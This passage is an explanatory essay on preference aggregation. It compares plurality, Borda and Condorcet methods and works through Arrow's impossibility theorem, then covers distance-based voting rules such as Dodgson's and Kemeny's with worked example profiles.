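# Choosing for a group by the closest consensus: distance-based preference aggregation compared with Arrow's framework and utilitarianism

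## What is the problem of aggregating preferences?

Preference aggregation is the task of turning several people's preferences into one choice, or one ranking, for the group. Examples include voters electing a president, a committee filling a post, and friends deciding where to eat. The field that studies it, social choice theory, dates back to eighteenth-century France and grew rapidly in the twentieth century. Economists, philosophers, political scientists and computer scientists now work on it.

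With only two options, there is little dispute that the group should vote and the larger side should win. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only method for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and makes an option the winner whenever it was tied or ahead and a voter shifts toward it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* counts this among the main formal arguments for majority rule. Choosing becomes harder with three or more options, because "what most people want" can then mean several different things, which may favor different options.

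### Rankings, profiles and rules

An option is anything the group could choose, such as a candidate, a policy or a restaurant. A ranking lists the options from best to worst, so abc means "a first, b second, c last". It must place one option above the other in every pair, and if it places a above b and b above c, it must also place a above c. There are six possible rankings of three options and 24 of four.

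A profile is the list of all the voters' rankings. A voting rule that treats all voters alike depends only on how many voters hold each ranking, so the profiles below give those counts. The profile is the rule's only input, and it doesn't show how strongly any voter prefers a to b or whether a ballot is honest or tactical.

Some rules output a winner (or several, in a tie) and others output a group ranking of all the options. It is easy to convert between the two. The option at the top of a group ranking is the winner, and a rule that picks winners can produce a ranking if we repeatedly strike the winner from every ballot and run the rule again on the remaining options. The difference still matters because a group ranking must be free of contradictions from top to bottom, which is a demanding requirement.

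The most widely used rule is plurality, under which the option with the most first places wins. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, illustrates its weakness with a case from the Roman Senate. A consul had died, possibly at the hands of his freedmen, and the senators could acquit the freedmen, banish them or put them to death. In Grossi's numbers, 102 senators prefer acquittal, then banishment, then death; 101 prefer banishment, then acquittal, then death; and 100 prefer death, then banishment, then acquittal. Pliny, who chaired the session and wanted an acquittal, demanded a plurality vote, which acquittal would win with about a third of the votes. Yet 201 of the 303 senators would rather banish than acquit, and 203 would rather banish than execute. Plurality takes in nothing but first places, so none of this affects the result. (Pliny's plan failed, as it happens. The senators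 who wanted death switched to banishment, and banishment won. Tactical voting is a large subject of its own; from here on, suppose that all ballots are sincere.)

### Borda against Condorcet

The case for banishment rests on majority comparisons. The result of each comparison depends only on how many voters rank each of two options above the other. An option that wins all of its comparisons is called the Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who defended pairwise majority voting in a 1785 essay.

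His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a different rule. Under Borda's rule, each ballot gives an option one point for every option the voter ranks below it, and the option with the most points wins. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. Any rule that gives fixed points for positions is called a scoring rule. Plurality is also a scoring rule, with 1 point for first place and 0 for the rest. Formula One has long chosen its champions by scoring rules, with each race treated as a voter.

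Five voters are enough to make the two proposals disagree. Call this Profile 1:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | abc |
| 2 | bca |

Three voters rank the options a, b, c from best to worst, and two rank them b, c, a. Option a beats both b and c by 3–2, so it is the Condorcet winner, and b beats c by 5–0. The Borda count gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, so it chooses b with 7 points, ahead of a with 6 and c with 2.

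Adding up each option's votes in the head-to-head contests gives the same scores: a gets 3 against b and 3 against c, b gets 2 against a and 5 against c, and c gets 2 against a and none against b. Borda and Condorcet were therefore working from the same comparisons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* explains, Condorcet counts how many contests an option wins, while Borda also takes account of the margins.

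The case for a in Profile 1 is that three of the five voters prefer it to b. If c dropped out, Borda's rule would also elect a, by 3 points to 2, although no voter would have changed their mind about a and b. It seems odd that the presence of c, which every voter ranks below b, should determine whether a or b wins. Condorcet made much the same objection to Borda's rule, that it lets irrelevant factors into the judgement.

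The case for b is that nobody ranks it last, whereas two of the five voters rank a last. The three voters who prefer a rank b second, while the two who prefer b rank c second. So a is one place ahead of b on three ballots, which makes 3, and b is two places ahead of a on two ballots, which makes 4. That difference of one is Borda's margin of 7 to 6. The case for b therefore depends largely on whether a gap of two places is evidence of a stronger preference than a gap of one. Sometimes it probably is, but the gap also depends on which options were on the ballot, and somebody who wanted b to win could have nominated c for that purpose.

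Other examples make a better case for Borda's rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one with 21 voters and four candidates, in which 3 voters rank them ABCD, 5 ACBD, 7 BDCA and 6 CBDA. Plurality elects A with 8 first places, although the other 13 voters all put A last. C is the Condorcet winner, but beats B by only 11–10, so one voter changing sides would reverse the result. B and C do equally well against A, but B beats D by 21–0 and C beats D by only 14–7. Borda's rule elects B, with 44 points to C's 38. A consistent follower of Condorcet has to hold that C's one-vote lead over B outweighs the seven extra votes B gets against D, which is a difficult position to hold.

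The dispute predates Borda and Condorcet. Ramon Llull proposed pairwise majority voting in the Middle Ages, and Nicolas Cusanus proposed a variant of Borda's rule in the fifteenth century. It has continued in recent decades, with Mathias Risse and Steven Brams arguing for the Condorcet winner and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett for Borda's rule. The French Academy of Sciences, to which Borda belonged, tried his rule but gave it up because voters could manipulate it. Borda replied, as Grossi quotes him, "My scheme is intended for only honest men."

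### When majorities go in a circle

Condorcet's proposal has a problem that Borda's does not, and Condorcet found it himself. There may be no Condorcet winner. Profile 2 has nine voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | abc |
| 3 | bca |
| 2 | cab |

Here a beats b by 6–3, b beats c by 7–2, and c beats a by 5–4. This is a majority cycle. Each of the nine voters has a coherent ranking, but the majority comparisons do not form one, so whichever option the group chooses, a majority would prefer another.

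Borda's rule can't produce a cycle, because it ranks the options by their point totals. But it doesn't settle Profile 2 either, because a and b tie with 10 points each, ahead of c with 7. Plurality elects a, which has four of the nine first places.

If every possible profile were equally likely, cycles would become more frequent as the numbers of voters and options grew, and we should expect them in a large electorate. Real electorates don't fit this assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work in which even small systematic departures from it can make cycles much rarer. But Grossi cites a theorem by David McGarvey which implies that, for any pattern of majority wins and losses between pairs of options, some profile produces it. A rule meant to work for every electorate therefore has to handle cycles, even if they are rare.

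### Three answers

For a long time, people invented particular rules and studied their properties, as Borda, Condorcet, Charles Dodgson (better known as Lewis Carroll) and the economist Duncan Black did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* credits the American economist Kenneth Arrow with reversing this approach by starting with the properties a rule ought to have and then asking which rules have them. One such property is the Pareto condition, which requires the group to rank one option above another if every voter does. In Profile 1, this means that b has to rank above c. Arrow's approach judges a rule by whether it meets the stated conditions, so it doesn't rely on intuitions about who ought to win in Profile 1. But Arrow's own theorem shows that no method can satisfy a short list of conditions, each of them plausible, when there are three or more options. Anyone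 who takes this approach therefore has to give up a condition and defend that choice. Borda's rule, for instance, violates Arrow's requirement that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how the voters rank those two, so the old disagreement over Profile 1 is now part of a disagreement about which condition to give up.

A utilitarian would judge the options by how well off people are with each, not by how people rank them, and would pick the one with the greatest total welfare. With two options, this can justify majority rule if every voter gains equally from getting their way, because the larger side then has the larger total gain. If some voters have more at stake, the total is greatest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010. But a profile does not contain the stakes. Suppose that in Profile 1 the three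 abc voters value a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, while the two bca voters value b at 1, c at 0.5 and a at 0. Then b has a total of 4.7 and a has 3. If the abc voters instead value b at 0.1, its total drops to 2.3 and a becomes the better choice, though no ballot has changed. A utilitarian would need to get these values from another source and make them comparable between people. Arrow thought this was hopeless, and wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Amartya Sen instead concluded from Arrow's theorem that rankings alone are too little to base a social decision on.

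Distance-based aggregation starts from profiles on which nobody would dispute the choice, such as those in which all voters have the same first choice. Most real profiles are not like that, but they are closer to agreement on some options than on others. One therefore defines what counts as a consensus, finds the consensus profile nearest to the actual one, and chooses the winner in that profile. Grossi gives Dodgson's rule, from 1876, as an example of a rule defined this way. A lot depends on how one defines "consensus" and "nearest". If a consensus only requires a Condorcet winner, Profile 1 is already a consensus on a. If all voters must have the same first choice, some of the five ballots have to change, and one has to determine which ones and by how much.

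Answering that requires a distance between rankings. A distance gives every pair of objects a non-negative number that meets three conditions. The number is zero exactly when the two objects are identical. X is as far from y as y is from x. The distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly.

The most common distance between rankings is the swap distance, also known as the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs of options that two rankings order differently. The two rankings in Profile 1, abc and bca, disagree about a and b and about a and c, but both put b before c, so the distance between them is 2. The swap distance gets its name because it is also the fewest swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn one ranking into the other. In this example, abc becomes bac, and bac becomes bca. With three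 options, the greatest possible distance is 3, between a ranking and its reverse, such as abc and cba. In Profile 2, each of the three groups of voters is at a distance of 2 from both of the others.

The three conditions also allow other choices, such as the discrete distance, which is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for any two that differ. By that measure, a voter with the ranking abc is as far from acb as from cba, although acb has the same favourite and cba is the complete opposite. The conditions don't settle whether such differences in degree should count, so that has to be decided when choosing a distance.

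## What do the classic impossibility theorems rule out?

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn a profile into a group ranking. Arrow allowed ties, both on the ballots and in the result. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result always compares every pair of options and is transitive, so if a is at least as high as b, and b is at least as high as c, then a is at least as high as c.
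- Pareto condition: if every voter ranks a above b, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every voter orders a and b the same way in two profiles, the group orders a and b the same way in both.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the other voters think.

A rule can easily meet four of the five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails only social ordering, because it can produce cycles like the one in Profile 2. Borda's rule fails only independence. A rule that copies one voter's ballot fails only non-dictatorship, and a rule that ignores the ballots and always returns the same ranking fails only the Pareto condition.

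In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow derived the Pareto condition from independence and two other assumptions instead of assuming it. One is that an option never falls in the group ranking because it rose on somebody's ballot. The other is that the group's preference between two options is never fixed regardless of how people vote. He described all his conditions as value judgements that "could be called into question", and people have questioned independence the most.

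Profile 1 shows how Borda's rule violates independence, since b wins but a would win if c dropped out. Strictly, independence compares two profiles over the same options, so a proper example has to keep c on the ballot. If the two bca voters change their ranking to bac, a has 8 points and b has 7. The group now ranks a above b, even though no voter has changed how they rank a against b.

### Why the conditions conflict

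Geanakoplos (2005) gives a one-page proof in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*. For any rule that meets the first four conditions, he shows that some voter can move an option from the bottom of the group ranking to the top, and then that this voter is a dictator.

If every voter puts b either first or last, the group must also put b first or last, even if the voters are evenly split. Suppose it didn't. Then the group would rank some option a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as another option c. Now suppose every voter who doesn't already rank c above a moves c above a. Since b is at one end of each ballot, neither a nor c has to pass it, so every voter still orders a and b as before, and b and c as before. By independence, the group still ranks a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, so by transitivity it ranks a at least as high as c. But every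 voter now prefers c to a, so the Pareto condition requires the group to rank c above a, which is a contradiction.

Under independence, a group can't change its order of two options unless some voter changes their order of those two. Borda's rule violates this condition. If two voters have the ballots bac and acb, then a gets 3 points, b gets 2 and c gets 1. If both voters then move c above a, the ballots become bca and cab, and c gets 3 points, b gets 2 and a gets 1. The group has reversed its order of a and b, and of b and c, although neither voter changed their order of either pair.

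Next, suppose every voter puts b last. By the Pareto condition, the group puts b last too. The voters then move b from last place to first, one voter at a time. When every voter has b first, the group must also put b first. At every stage b is at one end of every ballot, so the group never ranks it in the middle. Some voter's move must therefore take b from the bottom of the group ranking to the top. This person is called the pivotal voter.

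There is nothing sinister about that yet. In a vote of five to four, each of the five is pivotal. The trouble is that independence turns this influence in one profile into power in all of them. Take two other options, a and c, and suppose the pivotal voter ranks a first, then b, then c. Leave b where the other voters had it at the moment of the pivotal move, and let them order a and c however they like. Two comparisons now settle the matter:

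- On a and b, every ballot agrees with the profile just before the pivotal move, when b was at the bottom of the group ranking. By independence, the group puts a above b.
- On b and c, every ballot agrees with the profile just after the move, when b was at the top. By independence, the group puts b above c.

By transitivity, the group puts a above c, whatever the other voters think of a and c. By independence, the position of b can't affect the group's order of a and c, so the group puts a above c whenever the pivotal voter does.

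That leaves the comparisons that involve b. Repeating the argument with c in place of b gives a voter who dictates the order of a and b. This must be the original pivotal voter, because that voter's single move changed the group's order of a and b while all the other ballots stayed the same. The same reasoning works for every other option compared with b, so the pivotal voter is a dictator.

Grossi proves the theorem with coalitions instead. A coalition that can always get its way on one pair of options can do so on every pair, and the voters shared by two such coalitions also form such a coalition. In a finite electorate, one can therefore keep shrinking the coalition until only one voter is left.

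### Two options, and tactical voting

With two options there is only one pair to compare, so independence excludes nothing. May's theorem shows that majority rule is then the only rule that meets three conditions: anonymity (equal treatment of voters), neutrality (equal treatment of options) and positive responsiveness (an option that is tied or ahead wins outright if a voter shifts toward it). Suppose a rule let an option with four votes beat one with five. By anonymity and neutrality, four votes would always beat five. An option with four votes would therefore win, but would lose if one voter switched to it, which violates positive responsiveness. A tie at five to four is ruled out for a similar reason. Grossi adds that if positive responsiveness is weakened to require only that extra support not hurt an option, rules that require a larger majority and otherwise declare a tie also meet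 the conditions.

Independence amounts to treating each pair of options as a separate election. If there are three options and May's conditions hold for each pair, the result is pairwise majority voting, which produces a cycle in Profile 2. Arrow's theorem is much stronger because it replaces May's conditions with two weaker ones, the Pareto condition and the requirement that there be no dictator.

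Both theorems treat the ballots as the voters' true preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a theorem about voters who may lie. It applies to rules that accept every profile of strict rankings, always pick exactly one winner, and allow at least three different options to win. If no voter can ever get a winner they like better by submitting a false ranking, the rule is a dictatorship. With only two options, majority rule is not a dictatorship and still gives voters no reason to lie, because voting for the option you like less can never help the one you prefer.

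The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a voter gaining by lying under Borda's rule. One voter ranks four candidates ABCD and two rank them BACD, so B wins with 8 points to A's 7. If the first voter pretends to rank them ACDB, B falls to 6 and A wins. The lie works because Borda's rule violates independence, so moving B below C and D changes the result between A and B. The theorem doesn't show how often voters can gain by lying, or how much they would need to know about the other ballots to do so.

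### Four ways out

In 1950 Arrow thought that the only condition that could be dropped was the requirement that the rule work for a wide range of preferences. The best-known restriction is to single-peaked preferences, where the options can be arranged along a line so that every voter has a favourite and likes the options less the further they lie from it in either direction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa ranks hot first, then warm, then cold. Mama ranks cold first, then warm, then hot. Baby ranks warm first, then hot, then cold. Warm beats hot by 2–1 and cold by 2–1, and hot beats cold by 2–1, so there is no cycle. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that cycles never occur when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, and that the median voter's favourite wins. Here the median voter is Baby, so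 warm wins. The median voter and everyone who wants something hotter prefer the median voter's favourite to any colder option, and together they form a majority. The same reasoning applies to hotter options.

The median also resists tactical voting. A voter who wants a temperature colder than the median can shift the median only by claiming to want one hotter than it, which makes the result worse for them.

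Profile 1 is single-peaked in the order a, b, c. Three of the five voters rank a first, so the median favourite is a, which is Condorcet's choice. Borda's rule still chooses b. It also still violates independence, since the ballots remain single-peaked after the two voters switch from bca to bac. The restriction therefore fixes majority voting but not Borda's rule. Profile 2 isn't single-peaked in any order, because each option is last on some ballot, and the middle one of three options can't be last on a single-peaked ballot.

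Sen (1999) notes in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that even the weakest restrictions that guarantee consistent majorities would often fail in practice, especially when people are dividing something up. Suppose A, B and C share a cake and each wants as much as possible. A and B plan to take half each. C can offer A two thirds and keep a third, which A and C both prefer. B, now left with nothing, can then offer C two thirds and keep a third, which B and C both prefer. But A and B both prefer the original split to this one, so the majorities form a cycle. There is some evidence that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to a common line, but it is hard to see how it would help here unless people stopped caring only about their own slice.

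Another response is to drop transitivity. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow should not expect a group to be rational in the way a person is. Arrow replied that transitivity keeps the choice from depending on the path that leads to it. Profile 2 supports Arrow's point, because whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner. If the group votes on a against b and then on the winner against c, it chooses c. If it starts with b against c, it chooses a, and if it starts with c against a, it chooses b.

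A weaker requirement is that strict preferences be transitive, while ties need not be. A rule that ranks one option above another when all voters agree, and otherwise declares a tie, meets this requirement and Arrow's other conditions. In Profile 1 it ranks b above c and ties a with both, which gives little guidance. Gibbard showed that every rule meeting these conditions has an oligarchy, a set of voters who prevail whenever they all agree and any of whom can veto a strict preference. In this example the oligarchy is the whole electorate. A smaller oligarchy would settle more comparisons, but it would leave some voters out.

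Another possibility is to have voters grade each option on a common scale, say from "terrible" to "excellent", instead of only ranking them. The group can then rank the options by their median grades. The order of a and b depends only on the grades of a and b, and the rule meets Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem didn't cover this. But grading requires voters to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If each has their own standards, the grades may carry no more information than the rankings, and a closely related impossibility theorem applies.

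Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains even if we know how strongly each person prefers a to b, unless we can also compare utilities between people. Without such comparisons, multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten is only a change of units, so it mustn't alter the group's ranking, but it could alter which option has the largest sum. Knowing only who is worse off than whom is enough to remove the impossibility, since the group can then rank options by the position of the worst-off person. With finer comparisons it could use the utilitarian sum, which John Harsanyi defended in 1955. Sen thinks we make rough comparisons all the time, and points out that few people would doubt that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost.

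The last way out is to weaken independence, as Borda's rule does and as distance-based rules that produce a ranking generally must. A textbook chapter, Stanford University's *Aggregation*, gives a weaker condition that Borda's rule satisfies. If each voter ranks a and b in the same order in two profiles, with the same number of options between them, then a must not win in one profile and b in the other. Under this condition, a third option c can affect the choice between a and b only by entering or leaving the positions between them. Whether this is a serious loss depends on why anyone would want full independence.

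### Is independence a reasonable demand?

Arrow's main argument in 1950 was about a candidate who dies after the votes are in. Surely, he wrote, one should cross out the dead candidate's name and choose among the others using the rest of each ballot. In his supporting example, two voters rank the candidates xyzw and one ranks them zwxy. Under Borda's rule, x leads z by 7 points to 5, but if y is removed, they tie at 4 each, even though all three voters prefer x to y.

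Arrow's argument from the dead candidate is weaker than it looks. Bengt Hansson pointed out in 1973 that independence concerns what happens when preferences change, and a candidate's death changes nobody's preferences. A club that uses Borda's rule can also follow Arrow's recommendation by striking the dead candidate from every ballot and counting again, so that opinions of that candidate don't affect the new result. It just can't rely on the old group ranking to give that result. Independence is needed only if a single, fixed group ranking has to give the right choice from every smaller set of options, and it isn't obvious why a club should want that.

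Arrow later added that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. Gerry Mackie replies that independence also excludes preferences about available ones. Under independence, the group's ranking of Gore and Bush in the 2000 American presidential election could not depend on what voters thought of Nader, even though he was on the ballot and his support was as observable as theirs.

Iain McLean defends independence on different grounds, arguing that a voting rule without it is open to gross manipulation. The Borda example above supports him. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that giving up Borda's rule won't fully prevent manipulation unless preferences are restricted or somebody is a dictator. McLean's argument is therefore a reason to prefer rules that are harder to manipulate, and that difficulty is a matter of degree.

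Other critics think independence excludes morally relevant information. Marc Fleurbaey gives the example of dividing fruit between Ann and Bob. One way to judge whether a division is fair is to ask whether either would prefer the other's basket. But independence rules out using the answer to compare that division with some alternative, because the answer depends on preferences about a third option, the division with the baskets swapped. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls independence "an unfortunate idea" and blames the influence of logical positivism on the economics of Arrow's day.

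Arrow was less dogmatic about independence than his critics sometimes suggest. He imagined that people have divided bread and wine fairly, with more wine and less bread for those who love wine, and that all the wine is then destroyed. He thought the wine-lovers should not get extra bread, because "desires in conflict with reality are not entitled to consideration", but he admitted that this was a value judgement and that independence was "perhaps more doubtful" than his other conditions when applied to people's tastes. His answer is plausible for wine that no longer exists, but much less so for c in Profile 1, which the group could still choose. The better argument for independence in that case is the practical one that somebody may have nominated c only to help b. How much that matters depends on who controls the list of options.

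## How does distance to a consensus pick a winner?

In Profile 1, Borda's rule looked like a points system under which the presence of c decides between a and b. We can also arrive at the rule without points, by counting how many swaps of neighbouring options the voters would have to make on their ballots before they all had the same favourite. Making a everyone's favourite takes four swaps and making b everyone's favourite takes three, so the voters are closer to agreeing on b, and b wins.

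Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, study the general form of this idea. To use it, one has to choose three things:

1. A consensus class, which is a set of profiles in which the right outcome is taken to be beyond dispute, together with the winner of each.
2. A distance between two ballots, which measures how much a voter's ranking would have to change.
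3. A norm, which combines the changes of all the voters into one number, usually their sum or their maximum.

An option's score is the distance from the actual profile to the nearest consensus profile in which that option wins. The score only measures how far the voters are from agreeing on that option, and calculating it doesn't change any ballots. The group elects the option with the lowest score, or several options if they tie.

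Let v₁, …, vₙ be the actual ballots and w₁, …, wₙ the ballots in some consensus profile. If d is the distance between ballots and N is the norm, the distance between the two profiles is N(d(v₁, w₁), …, d(vₙ, wₙ)). A distance built voter by voter like this is called a votewise distance.

### What to count as agreement, and how to measure

Elkind and colleagues use four consensus classes, each wider than the one before:

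- Same ranking: all voters have the same ranking, and its top option wins.
- Same first choice: all voters put the same option first, but may disagree about the rest.
- Majority's first choice: more than half of the voters put the same option first.
- Condorcet winner: one option beats every other head to head.

The result is hard to dispute when all voters have the same favourite. The two wider classes are more contentious. Profile 1 belongs to both because three of the five voters put a first, but anyone who thinks b should win there would deny that it is a consensus on a. Adopting either class therefore means siding with Condorcet on Profile 1 before measuring any distances. Profile 2 belongs to none of the four classes. A group could also define its own class, such as the profiles in which two thirds of the voters share a first choice.

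Besides the discrete distance and the swap distance, a common way to compare two ballots u and v is Spearman's distance, d(u, v) = Σ |pos(u, x) − pos(v, x)|. Here pos(u, x) is the position of option x in ballot u, and the sum runs over all options, so it adds up how many places each option moves. With three options, the distances from abc to the other five rankings are:

| From abc to | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
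|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Spearman | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's distance puts bca and cba equally far from abc. In bca, a drops two places while b and c each rise one. In cba, a and c trade places. The swap distance puts bca closer to abc because bca still ranks b above c.

The norm determines how one voter's change weighs against another's. With the sum, a large change by one voter is worth making if it reduces the others' changes by more in total. With the maximum, only the largest change by any voter matters. Other norms, such as the square root of the sum of squares, fall in between, but Elkind and colleagues note that all the known votewise descriptions of common voting rules use either the sum or the maximum, and they see no obvious reason for this.

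### Five ways to measure Profile 1

The winner in Profile 1 (three abc voters, two bca voters) depends on the three choices:

| Consensus class | Distance | Norm | Cost of a | Cost of b | Cost of c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same first choice | Swap | Sum | 4 | 3 | 8 | b |
| Same first choice | Discrete | Sum | 2 | 3 | 5 | a |
| Same first choice | Swap | Maximum | 2 | 1 | 2 | b |
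| Same ranking | Swap | Sum | 4 | 5 | 10 | a |
| Condorcet winner | Swap | Sum | 0 | 1 | 4 | a |

In the top row, each abc voter can put b first with one swap, and the bca voters already have b first, so b needs 3 swaps. To put a first, each bca voter has to move it past c and then past b, which makes 4 swaps. Putting c first takes two swaps for each abc voter and one for each bca voter, a total of 8.

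With the discrete distance, two voters would have to replace their ballots to make a everyone's favourite, and three would have to do so for b, so a wins. The option with more first places wins because the distance no longer depends on how far an option is from the top of a ballot, which was two places for a on the bca ballots and one place for b on the abc ballots.

With the maximum, b wins because no voter has to make more than one swap for it, whereas a needs two swaps from each bca voter. The size of the two groups doesn't affect the result, so b would still win if there were 300 abc voters and only two bca voters.

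If the voters have to agree on a whole ranking, b needs more swaps. The closest ranking with b on top is bac, which is one swap away from each of the five ballots. When only the first choice mattered, the bca voters could keep their ballots, but now they also have to agree with the others about a and c. This adds two swaps to b's total and none to a's, so a wins.

Alternative a is already the Condorcet winner, so its distance from the Condorcet consensus is 0. The distance for b is one swap, because b would have a 3–2 majority over a if a single abc voter switched to bac. If the consensus instead requires a majority of voters to rank the same alternative first, each of the three alternatives has the same distance as under the Condorcet consensus.

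### Borda's rule and plurality

The top row gives Borda's rule for every profile. If a voter ranks k of the m options above x, bringing x to the top takes exactly k swaps, since each swap moves x past one option. That ballot gives x a Borda score of m − 1 − k. Over n voters, the total number of swaps for x is therefore n(m − 1) minus its total Borda score, so the option that needs the fewest swaps has the highest score.

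In Profile 1, n(m − 1) is 10, so the Borda scores of 6, 7 and 2 correspond to distances of 4, 3 and 8.

Plurality uses the same idea of consensus as Borda's rule but replaces the swap distance with the discrete distance. A voter who already ranks x first adds 0 to the total distance and every other voter adds 1, so the total for x is n minus its number of first places.

Spearman's distance also leads to Borda's rule. If x moves up k places, the other options must together move down k places, so the new ranking is at least 2k from the old one. Trading x with the top option, k places above it, gives a distance of exactly 2k. Every distance is therefore twice the swap distance, and the order of the options stays the same. So a rule can have more than one distance-based description.

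Other scoring rules need a weighted version of the swap distance, which Lerer and Nitzan introduced in 1985. It weights each swap by the difference in points between the two positions. If a rule gives 5, 2 and 0 points, for instance, moving an option from third place to second adds 2 to the distance, and moving it from second to first adds 3. If two neighbouring positions earn the same points, swapping the options in them adds nothing, so two different ballots can be at distance zero, which a true distance doesn't allow.

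### Dodgson's rule

Like Borda's rule, Dodgson's rule uses the swap distance and the sum, but its consensus is a Condorcet winner. An option's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps that would make it beat every other option.

In Profile 2 (four abc voters, three bca voters, two cab voters), option a loses only to c, by 4–5. If one bca voter changes to bac, a beats c by 5–4 and still beats b, so its score is 1. Option b loses to a by 3–6, so two of the abc voters have to move b above a, and its score is 2. Option c loses to b by 2–7, so all three bca voters have to move c above b, and its score is 3. Dodgson's rule elects a, which has the lowest score, whereas Borda's rule ties a and b.

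Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2016), in *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule*, admire Dodgson's rule as an early use of edit distance, a tool now standard in many fields that counts the fewest basic changes needed to turn one object into another. But the rule behaves badly in some elections, and Brandt collects examples of four defects in *Some Remarks on Dodgson's Voting Rule*.

Under Dodgson's rule, copying every ballot can change the winner. In Brandt's example with 12 voters, A loses only to C, by 4–8, and needs three swaps to get the seven votes that make a majority. D trails A by 5–7 and ties with both B and C, so it needs four swaps, and A wins. If each voter is replaced by three identical ones, A trails C by 12–24 and needs seven swaps, but D needs only six and wins. (With two copies of each voter, A and D tie at five.) The winner changes because one extra vote breaks a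 tie in an electorate of any size, whereas A's deficit against C grows with the number of voters. Hannu Nurmi has pointed out that a council's decision can therefore depend on how many seats it has, even if the council mirrors the electorate perfectly.

Under Dodgson's rule, an option can also lose because it gained support. Brandt takes an example from the economist Peter Fishburn with 43 voters, in which A wins with three swaps. C needs two more votes against B, but every ballot that ranks B above C has another option between them, so C needs four swaps. Suppose the five voters who rank the options BACD decide they like A best and change to ABCD. C is now directly below B on those ballots and needs only two swaps, so A loses.

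Adding a near-copy of an option can also change the winner under Dodgson's rule. With five ABC voters, four BCA voters and three CAB voters, A needs two swaps and B needs three, so A wins. If somebody nominates an option almost identical to C, and every voter ranks it just below C, A has to pass both options. A then needs four swaps, and B wins. So the complaint that somebody could nominate c in Profile 1 to help b also applies to Dodgson's rule, even though this rule always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

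Brandt's remaining example is more debatable. Of 29 voters, 15 rank D last, and D loses to each of the three other options by 14 votes to 15. Dodgson's rule still elects D, because moving D from last to first on one ballot takes three swaps and turns all three defeats into victories. A defender could reply that the rule is meant to measure how close an option is to beating all the others, and D is one voter away. The reply has some force, but it also shows that the rule gives little weight to the fact that 15 voters rank D last.

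The Dodgson score is also hard to compute. A swap can help an option against only one rival, and moving it past that rival may first require moving it past others it already beats, so computing the score means finding the best combination of ballots to change. This problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every large election, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even approximating the score closely is NP-hard, according to *Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson’s Voting Rule* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2020). The difficulty comes mainly from the number of options, so with few options a computer can find the winner even in a large electorate.

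Changing the norm from the sum to the maximum removes some of these problems. An option's score is then the number of rounds it needs to become the Condorcet winner if it moves up one place per round on every ballot where it isn't already first. Elkind and colleagues show that copying the electorate never changes the winner under this version, which is also easy to compute. But it can be less decisive. In Profile 2, each option becomes the Condorcet winner after one round, so all three tie. Brandt mentions other rules that elect the Condorcet winner, such as ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, which avoid all four defects and are quick to compute but aren't based on counting swaps to the nearest Condorcet winner.

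### Rules by consensus, distance and norm

The same three choices describe a number of other rules, many of which Elkind and colleagues list:

| Rule | Consensus class | Distance between ballots | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Same first choice | Discrete | Sum |
| Borda | Same first choice | Swap | Sum |
| Threshold | Same first choice | Swap | Maximum |
| Kemeny | Same ranking | Swap | Sum |
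| Litvak | Same ranking | Spearman | Sum |
| Majority Borda | Majority's first choice | Swap | Sum |
| Dodgson | Condorcet winner | Swap | Sum |
| Dodgson with maximum | Condorcet winner | Swap | Maximum |
| Voter replacement | Condorcet winner | Discrete | Sum |

The threshold rule elects the option whose worst position on any ballot is highest. Kemeny's rule finds the ranking with the smallest total swap distance to the ballots, and Litvak's rule does the same with Spearman's distance. Under both rules, the top option in that ranking wins.

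Elkind and colleagues obtained majority Borda by changing the consensus class for Borda's rule so that only a bare majority of voters has to put an option first. Each option's score is therefore the sum of its Borda points from the bare majority who rank it highest. In Profile 1, the best three ballots for each option give a 6 points, b 5 and c 2. The two voters who put a last no longer count against it, and a wins. Plurality is less sensitive to the choice of consensus class because, when discrete distances are summed over voters, the option with the most first places is closest both to being everyone's first choice and to being a majority's.

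### From Dodgson to a corrected claim

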